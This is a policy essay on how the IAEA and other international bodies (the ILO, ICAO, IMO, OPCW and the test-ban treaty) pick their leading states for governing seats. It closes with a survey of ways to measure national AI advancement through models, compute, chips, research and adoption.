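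### What governments asked for in 1994 and 1995

In November 1993 the Director General asked member states for written comments on the Board's membership. The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI as a Whole* (1994) reproduces the replies, in which several states criticized the test for designation. Chile called it vague and lacking in transparency. South Korea said it "lacks clarity" and suggested looking at how well states design, build and operate nuclear power plants, at their fuel cycles and at their contributions to the Agency. Ukraine said it had 14 reactors and produced more nuclear electricity than any other former Soviet republic except Russia.

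Other states proposed criteria that matched their own strengths. India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, listed expertise in the fuel cycle and the numbers of nuclear facilities, scientists and technicians, but not treaty membership. Egypt, which had no power reactors, wanted the Board to consider whether a state had joined the treaty and how important its political role was in its region. Mexico wanted credit for paying on time and for supporting non-proliferation.

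Britain saw no need for revision, but it described the existing test inaccurately. It cited Article VI for the criterion that members should be "committed to encouraging the development of nuclear energy technology". The article's test is how advanced a state is, which can differ from how committed it is. A country can strongly favour nuclear power but have little of it, or know a great deal about it while closing its plants.

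The Philippines told the Agency in June 1994 that designation was "an outmoded and undemocratic practice" and that the General Conference should elect every member of the Board. But ten months later it submitted criteria written by Carlito Aleta of the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute. Aleta acknowledged that developing nuclear weapons takes great technical skill, but he excluded weapons capability because the Agency deals with peaceful uses.

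This exclusion was sensible and would have harmed the leading states little, because the United States, Russia, France, Britain and China could all point to their civil nuclear industries instead. It was also incomplete, because Aleta gave high marks for taking part in every stage of the fuel cycle, and two of those stages, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce material for bombs as well as for reactors.

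Aleta proposed ten criteria for a country's nuclear infrastructure and three for its conduct as a member of the Agency. Some were easy to measure, such as the number of nuclear medicine centres per million people. Others would not have distinguished between countries. For example, a country with a working repository for high-level waste would rank as "very advanced", but no country had one in 1995. Aleta also wrote that a country that breaks agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty "is not considered advanced", which confuses good behaviour with technical ability. In his covering letter, the Philippine ambassador went further and said that only states in that treaty or a comparable arrangement should sit on the Board.

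### The expert group of 1995–97

On 16 June 1995 the Board agreed to set up a group of experts, open to all member states, to work on the criteria. Two Japanese ambassadors, first Akao and then Ikeda, led the consultations. The resulting list, which appears in the IAEA's 1997 report, has seven criteria with about seventy indicators. It closely resembles the 1989 scheme but has no weights.

| Item in 1989 | Weight in 1989 | Nearest criterion in 1997 | Examples of indicators in 1997 |
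|---|---|---|---|
| Energy production and industry | 7 | Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors; total capacity; operating experience |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | Source material and fuel-cycle activities | Enrichment capacity; tonnes reprocessed per year |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 | Radiation protection and nuclear safety | An effective and independent regulator |
| Research | 5 | Research and development | Patents; researchers with doctorates |
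| International collaboration | 3 | Contribution to international collaboration | Trainees received; experts lent to the Agency |
| Other applications | 3 | Nuclear applications | Radioisotopes produced; uses in medicine and farming |
| Uranium production | 1 | Part of the second criterion | Production of uranium |
| Part of international collaboration | none of its own | Safeguards and non-proliferation | Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

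The group marked each indicator according to how well it could be measured. A round bullet meant it could be counted if the statistics existed, as with the number of reactors. A triangle meant it could be answered yes or no, or graded in some other way, as with the ability to design and build a reactor. A diamond meant it would be hard to evaluate as it stood. The group apparently gave diamonds to only two indicators, a state's commitments to promoting peaceful uses and to universal nuclear disarmament.

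These marks were useful, but they also showed a bias in the data, because most of the countable indicators measure size. Every indicator for safety has a triangle, so a Board that relied on the numbers would have learned how many plants a country ran but almost nothing about how safely it ran them. The countable indicators also conflict. The list includes both total nuclear capacity, which favours the United States, and capacity per person, which favours Sweden.

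The group put question marks against two entries because its members disagreed about whether to include them. One was financial contributions to the Agency. The negotiators of 1956 had taken contributions out of the test for designation, and the United States had tried to bring money back into the debate in 1977. The indicators included payment of a state's assessed contribution, which depends mostly on national income. Paying in full or paying late does not show how advanced a state is, since even a poor country with no reactors can pay its small share in full.

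The other question mark in the Chairman's paper was against the whole criterion of safeguards and non-proliferation. The paper gives no reasons, but some of the leading states had an obvious reason to object. The indicators included having a comprehensive safeguards agreement and belonging to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons do neither. India would also have failed on membership of the treaty itself. States without nuclear weapons could reply that an agency created partly to stop the spread of these weapons should not give its best seats to countries that refuse its inspections. That is a good argument for making inspections a condition of membership, but accepting inspections does not show how advanced a state's nuclear technology is.

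### Why the group could not agree on weights

By the spring of 1997 there was "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but the group could not agree on how much each should count. Members could support the list because it didn't commit them to anything and each state could find something on it that it did well. Weights would have turned the list into a ranking, and every delegation could have worked out in advance whether it would gain or lose a seat under a proposed set of weights.

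Aamodt, Binner and Böhm agreed on weights in 1989, but they were only three people and did not need the consent of every government that might lose out.

Walker, the Board's chairman, thought agreement on weights was not "absolutely necessary or perhaps even possible". He proposed that the Board use the list as guidelines when designating members. This would have given the Board a common vocabulary and perhaps made some claims harder to defend. But a list of seventy indicators without weights can't settle a close contest, because each state can point to the indicators on which it leads.

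The Board never used the guidelines, because they failed along with the rest of Walker's package in 1997, although the main disputes were about seats and areas. The amendment approved in 1999 contains no criteria, and Mayhew finds that nobody has attempted a comparable exercise since.

The gap would matter more if the amendment took effect. Africa would then have two designated seats, but South Africa is the only African country with operating power reactors. To choose the second state, the Board would have to compare research reactors, uranium mines, hospitals or something else.

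### A ranking of seventeen states

The table below ranks the 13 states that appear to hold designated seats in 2026–27, plus South Korea, Ukraine, Spain and Sweden. Ranks are in brackets. The figures are approximate and describe the end of 2024, except that the nuclear share of Ukraine's electricity is for 2021, the last year before Russia's full-scale invasion. The Agency's public database, the Power Reactor Information System, has the exact numbers. The last column shows whether a country mines uranium (M), enriches it (E), makes fuel (F) or reprocesses spent fuel (R) for civil purposes.

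| State | Designated (inferred) | Reactors | Capacity, gigawatts | Nuclear share of electricity | Fuel cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | 94 (1) | 97 (1) | 18% (6=) | M, E, F |
| France | yes | 57 (2=) | 63 (2) | 67% (1) | E, F, R |
| China | yes | 57 (2=) | 55 (3) | 5% (12) | M, E, F, R |
| Russia | yes | 36 (4) | 27 (4) | 18% (6=) | M, E, F, R |
| South Korea | no | 26 (5) | 26 (5) | 32% (3) | F |
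| India | yes | 20 (6) | 6.9 (11) | 3% (14=) | M, F, R |
| Canada | yes | 17 (7) | 12.7 (7) | 13% (8) | M, F |
| Ukraine | no | 15 (8) | 13.1 (6) | 55% (2) | M |
| Japan | yes | 14 (9) | 12.6 (8) | 9% (10) | E, F |
| United Kingdom | yes | 9 (10) | 5.9 (12) | 12% (9) | E, F |
| Spain | no | 7 (11) | 7.1 (9) | 20% (5) | F |
| Sweden | no | 6 (12) | 7.0 (10) | 29% (4) | F |
| Argentina | yes | 3 (13) | 1.6 (14) | 7% (11) | F |
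| South Africa | yes | 2 (14) | 1.9 (13) | 4% (13) | M |
| Netherlands | yes | 1 (15) | 0.5 (15) | 3% (14=) | E |
| Germany | yes | 0 (16=) | 0 (16=) | 0% (16=) | E, F |
| Australia | yes | 0 (16=) | 0 (16=) | 0% (16=) | M |

If the Board chose the ten most advanced states by number of reactors alone, South Korea and Ukraine would gain designated seats, and Germany and the Netherlands would lose theirs. The ten would still come from five areas, so the Board would still have 13 designated seats and 35 members.

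Ranking states by capacity instead would put Spain and Sweden in the top ten in place of India and the United Kingdom. India would keep a seat as the most advanced state in MESA, but the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands would lose theirs. The ten would come from only four areas, so the Board would have 14 designated members and 36 members in all. The margins at the bottom of the ten are thin, and one more large reactor would put India ahead of both Spain and Sweden.

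The share of a country's electricity that comes from nuclear power is a poor measure of how advanced its nuclear technology is. If seats were assigned by this ranking, Russia and China would lose theirs. France is the only designated member that would be in the top ten, and most of the others would be small European countries such as Slovakia and Hungary.

Combining two of the columns shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that a state's capacity, *C*, counts as a fraction of the American figure and its nuclear share, *S*, as a fraction of the French one, with a weight of *w* on capacity:

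score = *w* × *C*/97 + (1 − *w*) × *S*/67.

China then scores about 0.57*w* + 0.07(1 − *w*), and Sweden about 0.07*w* + 0.43(1 − *w*). China ranks higher only if *w* is above about 0.42. If capacity counts for 40 per cent of the score, Sweden, with six reactors, ranks above China, with 57. The United States ranks above France only if capacity counts for more than about two-thirds.

### Four difficult cases

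South Korea has the best claim to a designated seat of any state without one. It is ahead of nine of the 13 designated members on number of reactors, generating capacity and nuclear share of electricity (in Japan's case only because 19 Japanese reactors were still idle), and it has exported its own reactor design. It is weaker on the fuel cycle because it neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses fuel, both of which its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States has long restricted. Giving heavy weight to these activities would penalise South Korea for staying out of the parts of the industry that most worry inspectors.

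Ukraine's case is less clear, because its rank depends on whether an assessor gives more weight to running reactors or to designing them. Six of its 15 reactors are at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022, and those six have supplied no electricity since that September. Without them, Ukraine still has as many reactors as Britain and slightly more capacity than Spain, but its reactors are Soviet designs.

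Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023. Spain's 1982 test used capacity at the end of the previous year, so Germany would have lost its seat under that test by 2024. The 1997 list would have favored Germany more, because it includes total operating experience, which never falls, and the ability to decommission plants, which Germany is now demonstrating on a large scale. Germany also still enriches uranium and makes reactor fuel. The underlying disagreement is whether "advanced" describes what a country knows or what it currently does, and the Statute supports either reading.

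Australia has never had a power reactor, and its federal law prohibits them. It would fall well outside the ten most advanced states on most measures, but it only needs to be the most advanced state in SEAP, where no other state has a power reactor either. Australia has a modern research reactor, produces medical isotopes and is one of the world's main uranium producers, so the wording on source materials helps it. The wording helps Kazakhstan much less, because although Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, it is in the same area as China, Japan and South Korea.

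### The case for leaving the test vague

Some members told the 1994 working group that designation "had worked well for a long time" and that the Board should not tamper with it. Their view has some merit, because with a vague test thirty-five governments can agree that a state belongs on the Board without agreeing why. A vague test also avoids sudden changes. No one had to reopen the Statute when Germany shut its reactors, or decide whether Japan's idle plants still counted after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

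A published formula would create its own problem by giving governments a reason to build whatever earned points. Under most of the proposed schemes, that includes enrichment and reprocessing plants, so the Agency would be rewarding states for acquiring the facilities its inspectors find hardest to monitor.

Even so, the vague criterion protects incumbents, because a challenger has no published standard to meet. Walker's guidelines would probably not have helped challengers much. South Korea has far more reactors and nuclear capacity than the Netherlands and gets a much larger share of its electricity from nuclear power, but the Dutch could answer that they enrich uranium. With seventy indicators to choose from, every incumbent could have found one on which it did well.

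France, which has held a designated seat since 1957, also complained in 1994, writing that the question of criteria "cannot be evaded or ignored" and needed proper examination. The working group's chairman asked members whether the Board should state each year which designated members were among the ten most advanced and which were there for their areas. The Board could have done this without weights or a full ranking, but it would have had to say openly that, for instance, the Netherlands was among the world's ten most advanced nuclear states and South Korea was not.

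A clearer test would put only three seats at risk, those of the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States, France, China, Russia, Canada and Japan rank in the top ten by both number of reactors and capacity. India, Australia, South Africa and either Argentina or Brazil can hold seats as leaders of their areas.

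## How other organizations choose their leading states

Five other treaties set seats aside for leading states or give them preference in elections. Together they use several methods that IAEA members have discussed and dropped, including a weighted formula, a ranking by a single statistic, and elections in which every member votes.

### Five tests for leading states

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets standards for working conditions. Governments have 28 of the 56 seats on its Governing Body, and employers and workers have the rest. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, ten of the 28 belong to "Members of chief industrial importance". The Governing Body decides which states these are "as occasion requires", after an impartial committee has considered it. A state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's annual Conference, but the list applies until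 the Conference rules. SunStar's Philippine report on the 2024 elections, *PH elected as deputy member of ILO Governing Body*, lists the ten as Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air travel. Its members elect a 36-state Council every three years, in three rounds. ICAO's rules reserve the first round for "States of chief importance in air transport", the second for other states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and the third for regional balance. The rules set no threshold for passengers or aircraft, so each government decides for itself which states are of "chief importance".

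The International Maritime Organization (IMO) elects its 40-member Council every two years. Ten seats are for states with "the largest interest in providing international shipping services", and ten are for those with "the largest interest in international seaborne trade" (IMO, 2025). The other 20 go to states with special maritime interests, chosen so that every major region has a place.

The IMO's predecessor had to include at least eight of "the largest ship-owning nations" on its safety committee, a more precise phrase that was later tested in court. In 1959 the Assembly left out Liberia and Panama, third and eighth in the world by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. The Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether it had broken the rule. In June 1960 the Court held, by nine votes to five, that it had. The judges took "largest"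 to mean registered tonnage, which left the Assembly no discretion over those eight seats. A court could hardly reduce "largest interest" to a single measure, because a state can have an interest in shipping through its shipowners, its flag or its ports.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a 41-member Executive Council. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each region a quota of seats and reserves part of it, "as a rule", for the states with "the most significant national chemical industry in the region". It reserves 16 seats this way: five for Western European and other states, four for Asia, three each for Africa and Latin America, and one for Eastern Europe. Each region is supposed to use "internationally reported and published data" to determine which states qualify, but must also take "other regional factors" into account.

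The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the closest in subject to the IAEA. At least a third of each region's seats on its 51-member Executive Council would go to states chosen for "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty as determined by international data". Each region would also apply any or all of three indicators, in its preferred order: how many of the treaty's monitoring stations a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring, and its contribution to the budget. With each region's third rounded up, at least 20 seats would be filled this way. Another seat in each region would go to the state that had waited longest, with ties broken alphabetically, so no region could exclude a member indefinitely. The treaty also assigns every state to a region, which the IAEA's members have failed to do, and places Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, over Iran's objection. The treaty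 has never entered into force, so no one has used these rules to fill a seat.

| Body | Seats for leading states | Who decides | Data | Term | Appeal provided for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 10 of 28 government seats | Governing Body, after a committee's advice | Gross domestic product, since 1983 | None fixed | To the Conference |
| ICAO | 10 of 36 at the 2025 election | All members, by secret ballot | None specified | 3 years | None |
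| IMO | 20 of 40 | All members, by secret ballot | None specified | 2 years | None |
| OPCW | 16 of 41, as a rule | Regional groups, then all members | Published data on chemical industry | 2 years | None |
| Test-ban treaty | At least 20 of 51 | Regional groups, then all members | International data and three indicators | 2 years | None |

### India's challenge to the labour organisation

The ILO's founders wanted a test that would keep politics out of the choice of leading states, but they failed, as the historian Thomas Gidney recounts in *The Development Dichotomy*. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Britain's representative wanted permanent seats for the five main victors of the First World War. Belgium's Emile Vandervelde did not think winning a war qualified a state for one. The delegates agreed instead on seats for eight states "of Chief Industrial Importance", which a committee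 of experts in London would identify.

The committee chose four measures of size and three ratios. The leading state on each of these seven received 100 points, and the others received points in proportion. Industrial population, horsepower and the merchant fleet counted double, so the highest possible total was 1,000. The table compares India with Switzerland, using figures compiled in 1921.

| Criterion | Weight | India | Switzerland |
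|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial population | 2 | 61.5 | 7.6 |
| Horsepower used in industry | 2 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Merchant fleet | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Length of railways | 1 | 92.3 | 7.9 |
| Industrial share of the population | 1 | 9.05 | 92.7 |
| Railways per square kilometre | 1 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Horsepower per head | 1 | 0.9 | 46.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **252.45** | **213.5** |

Among the 18 states assessed, India ranked fourth on the measures of size alone, behind Britain, Germany and France, but second from last on the ratios alone.

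The committee chose the states in October 1919 without these figures. Its British member admitted that it had picked those "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". They were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Belgium and Switzerland, which was included for its historic role in labour regulation. The American representative opposed seats for India and Canada because many Americans already resented the British Empire's six votes. When the United States then stayed out of the ILO, the Governing Body lent the American seat to Denmark, which scored 119 points on the later figures, less than half India's total.

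India complained within days of the original selection. It was still a British colony, and its delegates answered to a British cabinet minister, Edwin Montagu, so a seat for India would in practice have given Britain a second voice. But Montagu argued that the ILO should consider how many workers its rules would affect, not how efficient a country's industry was, and this argument did not depend on India's ties to Britain. The delegates also threatened to cut India's financial contribution.

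The Treaty of Versailles left disputes over the list to the Council of the League of Nations, the ILO's parent body. In August 1920 the Council refused to change the Governing Body mid-term but ordered new criteria for 1922. The ILO's committee hired the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, who proposed eight criteria, including the number of workers who needed international protection, migration, net production and foreign trade. The committee thought them better than the original seven but dropped them because too few governments could supply the figures. India, for example, could not calculate its total wealth or production.

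The committee went back to the 1919 criteria, and the argument moved to how to apply them. Adding up the points put India eighth, in Switzerland's place, but adding up each state's rank on every criterion, a method India called "hopelessly unscientific", put India eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands.

The definition of an industrial worker mattered even more. Gini had excluded most farm workers and craftsmen, which left India with 8 million industrial workers. India claimed 12 million, plus 25.8 million in agriculture. Counting just the 12 million, and leaving other states' figures unchanged, would have raised India's score to about 319 points and moved it from eighth place to fourth.

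India's delegates also attacked the ratios. They described a model state in the garden of the League's headquarters, with a tiny railway and a population that would fit on two chairs, half of it industrial. They said this state would rank as the fourth most important industrial state in the world under the committee's system. Their claim fits the arithmetic, since a state with full marks on the three ratios would receive 300 points, and only Britain, Germany and France could have scored higher.

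On 22 September 1922, the League Council decided in private to give seats to India and Canada, at the expense of Denmark and Switzerland. Poland had sent new statistics that put it eighth, ahead of India, but the Council took its claim less seriously. The French member said that the man in the street would consider India a greater industrial state than Sweden. The Council acknowledged in its report that political considerations had influenced the decision.

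Gidney takes the episode as evidence that no definition of industrial importance can be neutral. He is right that every government favoured the measure on which it did well. But after the Council removed two states, the eight it ended up with were exactly the top eight under the 1919 formula. The published criteria gave India an argument that South Korea, for example, lacks at the IAEA. India was also helped by Britain's seat on the Council, while Poland had only its statistics to support its claim.

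The ILO's director, Albert Thomas, protested that the Council could advise on the list but not decide it. To prevent further claims, an ILO commission proposed cutting the reserved seats to the six states whose rank nobody disputed. This would have removed India and Canada within weeks of their winning their claims to seats. The Conference voted 62 to 8 to keep eight reserved seats. The ILO changed how it ranked states several more times before settling on nominal gross domestic product (GDP) in 1983. India, which had argued since 1919 that the ranking should measure size rather than efficiency, still has its seat.

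### The amendment to abolish the ten seats

Using GDP made the ranking easier to calculate, but the other members still did not accept that a ranking should decide who sat on the Governing Body. In 1986 the ILO's Conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the ten seats and expand the Governing Body from 56 members to 112. Governments would hold 56 of the 112 seats, divided among Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe, with 12 to 15 for each region.

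Like the IAEA's 1999 amendment, the ILO amendment to abolish reserved seats needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members, or 125 of 187. Unlike the IAEA, the ILO also requires that at least five of the ten states with reserved seats ratify, so any six of them can keep the seats by not ratifying.

By 2024 the amendment had roughly the 125 ratifications it required, but only two of the ten, India and Italy, had ratified it. Brazil, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* lists neither Brazil nor China as a party. Three more ratifications from these eight would meet the condition.

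The ILO's amendment and the IAEA's are stalled for different reasons. Most ILO members have ratified and the privileged states are holding out, while at the IAEA most ordinary members have not accepted. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom accepted the IAEA amendment, which would keep their designated seats, but by 2024 had not ratified the ILO amendment, which would abolish their seats there.

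In 2021 the ILO's Conference adopted a resolution on the equality of member states and asked for a yearly account of efforts to complete the ratification. The latest account, the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), also records that in spring 2026 the Governing Body decided to determine the ten again, with help from a committee of experts, and put the decision on its agenda for November 2026.

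A new list could change who holds the seats even if the amendment never takes effect. In 2024 Canada's nominal GDP was larger than Brazil's or Russia's, which were almost equal. If the committee used that year's figures, Canada would replace one of the two, and a small movement in exchange rates could decide which. If it adjusted GDP for price differences, Indonesia would instead replace Italy in the top ten. A single statistic is easier to apply than seven criteria, but someone still has to choose the year and the exchange rate.

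### Do reserved seats protect a state from political defeat?

Russia is a leading state by almost any measure these bodies use, but it has lost seven elections across three of them since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia had held one of the ICAO Council seats for states of chief importance, but in the 2022 ballot it received 80 votes and needed 86. FlightGlobal reported that it was the only one of eleven candidates to fail, and the other ten each received at least 147 votes. Russia asked for another vote, and the Assembly's president called the situation "unprecedented", according to Aviación al Día's *Russia loses its seat on the ICAO Council* (2022). The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025) reported that Russia ran again on 27 September 2025 and received 87 votes when it needed 93. If the threshold was a bare majority, about 47 per cent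 of those voting supported Russia each time. The Council elected in 2025, which ICAO (2025) lists without Russia, serves until 2028.

In 2023, eleven states stood for the ten IMO Council seats for providers of shipping services, and only Russia lost, according to European Pravda's *Russia not elected to UN ship agency's governing council* (2025). The same thing happened on 28 November 2025. Peachey (2025), in *Russia fails in bid to return to IMO top table*, reported that all ten winners received more than 140 votes. Ships & Ports' *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat* gives Russia 87 votes out of 170, but this was also Russia's ICAO total two months earlier, so the figure may be a mix-up. If it is correct, Russia lost despite support from slightly more than half the voters, because ten other states had more.

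The OPCW's result is the most informative, because its treaty's wording is much firmer than "chief importance". One of Eastern Europe's five seats should as a rule go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry, which is almost certainly Russia. Yet Russia lost its seat in November 2023, when the region's seats went to Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania, according to Interfax's *Russia loses seat on OPCW Executive Council following vote*. It failed to regain a seat a year later, with 56 votes against 128 for Czechia and 86 for North Macedonia, according to Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*. In November 2025 it received 51 votes, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Slovenia received 122, Slovakia 107 and Ukraine 99, according to Krychkovska (2025), in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation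 for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

Each OPCW region normally puts forward an agreed list, which leaves the full membership nothing to decide. Eastern Europe could not agree on a list in 2025, so all the members voted, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. A rule about chemical industry did little to help Russia because the 150 or so governments voting could choose on other grounds. Russia's next chance to be elected is at the conference due in November 2026.

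Russia kept its seats at the IAEA and the ILO after invading Ukraine. It was still on the IAEA Board in September 2026 and still held one of the ten permanent government seats on the ILO's Governing Body in 2024. The Governing Body condemned the invasion in March 2022 and suspended technical assistance to Russia, but did not remove Russia from its seat.

The comparison suggests that the method of selection protects a leading state's seat more than the wording of the criteria does. At ICAO and the IMO, even a clearly important state must stand as a candidate, and any government can vote against it in secret without arguing that it is unimportant. At the ILO, nobody votes on the ten states of chief industrial importance in an ordinary year. At the IAEA, a government that wants Russia off the Board has to single it out from the Board's list, and Russia and 12 other designated members also vote.

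Removing Russia would also require a more strained legal argument than passing over a candidate in an election. Even if Russia were not in the top ten, it would probably have the best claim to Eastern Europe's designated seat, so the Board would have to find that another state in the region, presumably Ukraine, was more advanced.

Russia could still lose its seat if enough governments wanted it removed, as South Africa did in 1977. If today's Board divided in the same proportions as the ICAO Assembly, Russia would get 16 or 17 of the 35 votes and lose. The Board meets in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any government has asked for a vote on Russia, or whether its opponents have counted their likely votes and decided that they would fail.

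### Precision and disputes

Precise tests have not always produced fewer disputes. The ILO's seven criteria had exact weights and led to three years of argument. Its single statistic, GDP, has caused less argument, partly because the figures already exist for other purposes and no delegation has to supply new ones to support its claim. Gini's criteria lacked this advantage. ICAO's phrase is so vague that states have little to dispute about its meaning, and those that lose complain about the vote instead.

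| Body | How precise the test is | How far it has limited disputes |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 1919–22 | Exact formula, with uncertain data and definitions | Very little: India, Poland, Spain and Switzerland all contested it |
| ILO, since 1983 | One statistic, though the year and exchange rate matter | Considerably over who ranks where, but not over whether the seats should exist |
| ICAO | Vague | Not much argument over its meaning; Russia disputed its defeat in 2022 and asked for a new vote in 2025 |
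| IMO's predecessor, safety committee | Precise once the Court took "largest" to mean registered tonnage | It settled the claims of Liberia and Panama, after a court case |
| IMO Council | Vague | Ten of eleven leading candidates won easily in 2025, while Russia lost |
| OPCW | One kind of data, with room for "other regional factors" | Only while a region agrees on a list; Eastern Europe failed to in 2025 |
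| Test-ban treaty | Several indicators, ranked by each region | Unknown, because the treaty is not in force |
| IAEA | Undefined | Few open contests over individual seats, but decades of argument over criteria and representation |

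## Measuring who is most advanced in AI

If an AI agency copied the IAEA's arrangement, its members would have to decide which states are "most advanced in AI", or at least agree on which states to name. They could look at a country's best models, its computing capacity, its chip industry, its researchers, how widely its people use AI, or its ability to test AI systems and keep them secure. Companies and research groups already publish figures on most of these. But countries rank differently depending on the measure, and a government could easily inflate several of the figures.

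### Models

The most direct evidence is the quality of a country's best model, the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced such a ranking, along with separate ones for infrastructure and use. Only seven countries had a model among the world's 200 best. OpenAI's GPT-5 led at the time. China's best model was 5.3 months behind it, South Korea's 5.9, France's 7.0, Britain's 7.7, Canada's 7.8 and Israel's 11.6, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

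An agency would probably care most about how capable a state's best models are, because the most capable systems are the ones it would exist to control. Outsiders can measure capability fairly well by running the same tests on any model they can use. But developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests, and a company may keep its best model to itself. A government could also take a foreign model that anyone may download, train it a little further and present it as a national achievement.

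Counting notable models produces a similar order. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a list of such models kept by the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea five, while Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, looking at technical advances, historical significance and citations.

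A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. Under that rule, a government could get its country into the table by paying for one researcher on somebody else's project. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the computing used to train the same models, instead divides each multinational model equally among its countries.

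### Computing capacity

Analysts measure AI compute, the specialised computing capacity used to train and run models, in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The world had about 17.1 million of these at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses earlier Epoch data, puts the European Union below 5 per cent and all remaining countries together at about 5 per cent.

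A country needs compute to train a leading model, but having plenty of it does not mean that anyone there can train one. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

Outsiders can see a large data centre in satellite images but not which chips are inside. Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates on company statements, analysts' reports and press coverage. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for China based on known sites as lower bounds because the country discloses so little.

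Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. That leaves roughly 1.3 million from other sources, so the total could be from 1.6 to 2.9 million, or 9 to 17 per cent of the world's compute. Even the lower figure would be more than any other country except the United States has.

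The easiest way for a state to inflate its score is to announce data centres it has not built. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It ranks China seventh, with 400,000.

The ranking evidently includes planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster database lists two planned projects in Abu Dhabi that add up to 22.5 million H100-equivalents, but the smaller project is part of the larger, so this total counts some chips twice. South Korea's 5.1 million matches the figure for a single planned site. Epoch labels these figures as very rough estimates, based on each project's planned power use.

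The choice of unit greatly affects how China compares with the United States, even without smuggling or announcements. China has 59 per cent as much data-centre power capacity as the United States (31.9 gigawatts against 53.7), but about 14 per cent as much AI compute and 8 per cent as many data centres.

### Chips and research

Chip production is easier to verify because advanced factories are few and enormous, but using it as the measure would immediately give the agency a diplomatic problem. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, and Taiwan belongs to neither the United Nations nor the IAEA. Crediting Taiwan's factories to China would fit Beijing's claim to the island, but it would count the chips as China's even though the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China.

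Other countries control different stages of production. The American company Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are leading makers of the memory those chips need. The Dutch company ASML builds advanced machines for printing chips, so the Netherlands could claim a seat in an AI agency largely because of one company.

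Trade statistics are a poor guide to which states are most advanced in AI. About $50 billion of American net chip imports arrive inside other goods, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). AEI also notes that chips made in Taiwan and South Korea are worth more on average than those made in China, so a government could raise its total by counting many cheap chips. Epoch expects the AI chips that the Chinese company Huawei produces in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's.

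Which countries lead in AI research depends on whether they are compared by totals or ratios, an issue India argued over with the ILO in 1919. China publishes the most AI papers, receives the largest share of citations and is granted the most patents. The United States still has the most AI specialists, although the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and South Korea has the most AI patents per head.

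Papers and patents are easy to count, which makes it tempting to produce them in bulk. China files fewer than 10 per cent of its patent applications abroad, according to a May issue of MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), so only Chinese examiners review most of them. Citations are harder to inflate, and China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers still rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

### Use and testing

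The share of people who use AI partly reflects a country's skills and infrastructure, but it is weak evidence of whether the country can build AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. It adjusts data from its own software for market share, internet access and population, according to its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. A person counts as a user after one visit to any of 19 AI tools, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, a Polish report on the method.

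In Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest rates of AI adoption among working-age people, at 73.3 and 64.3 per cent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0 per cent (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

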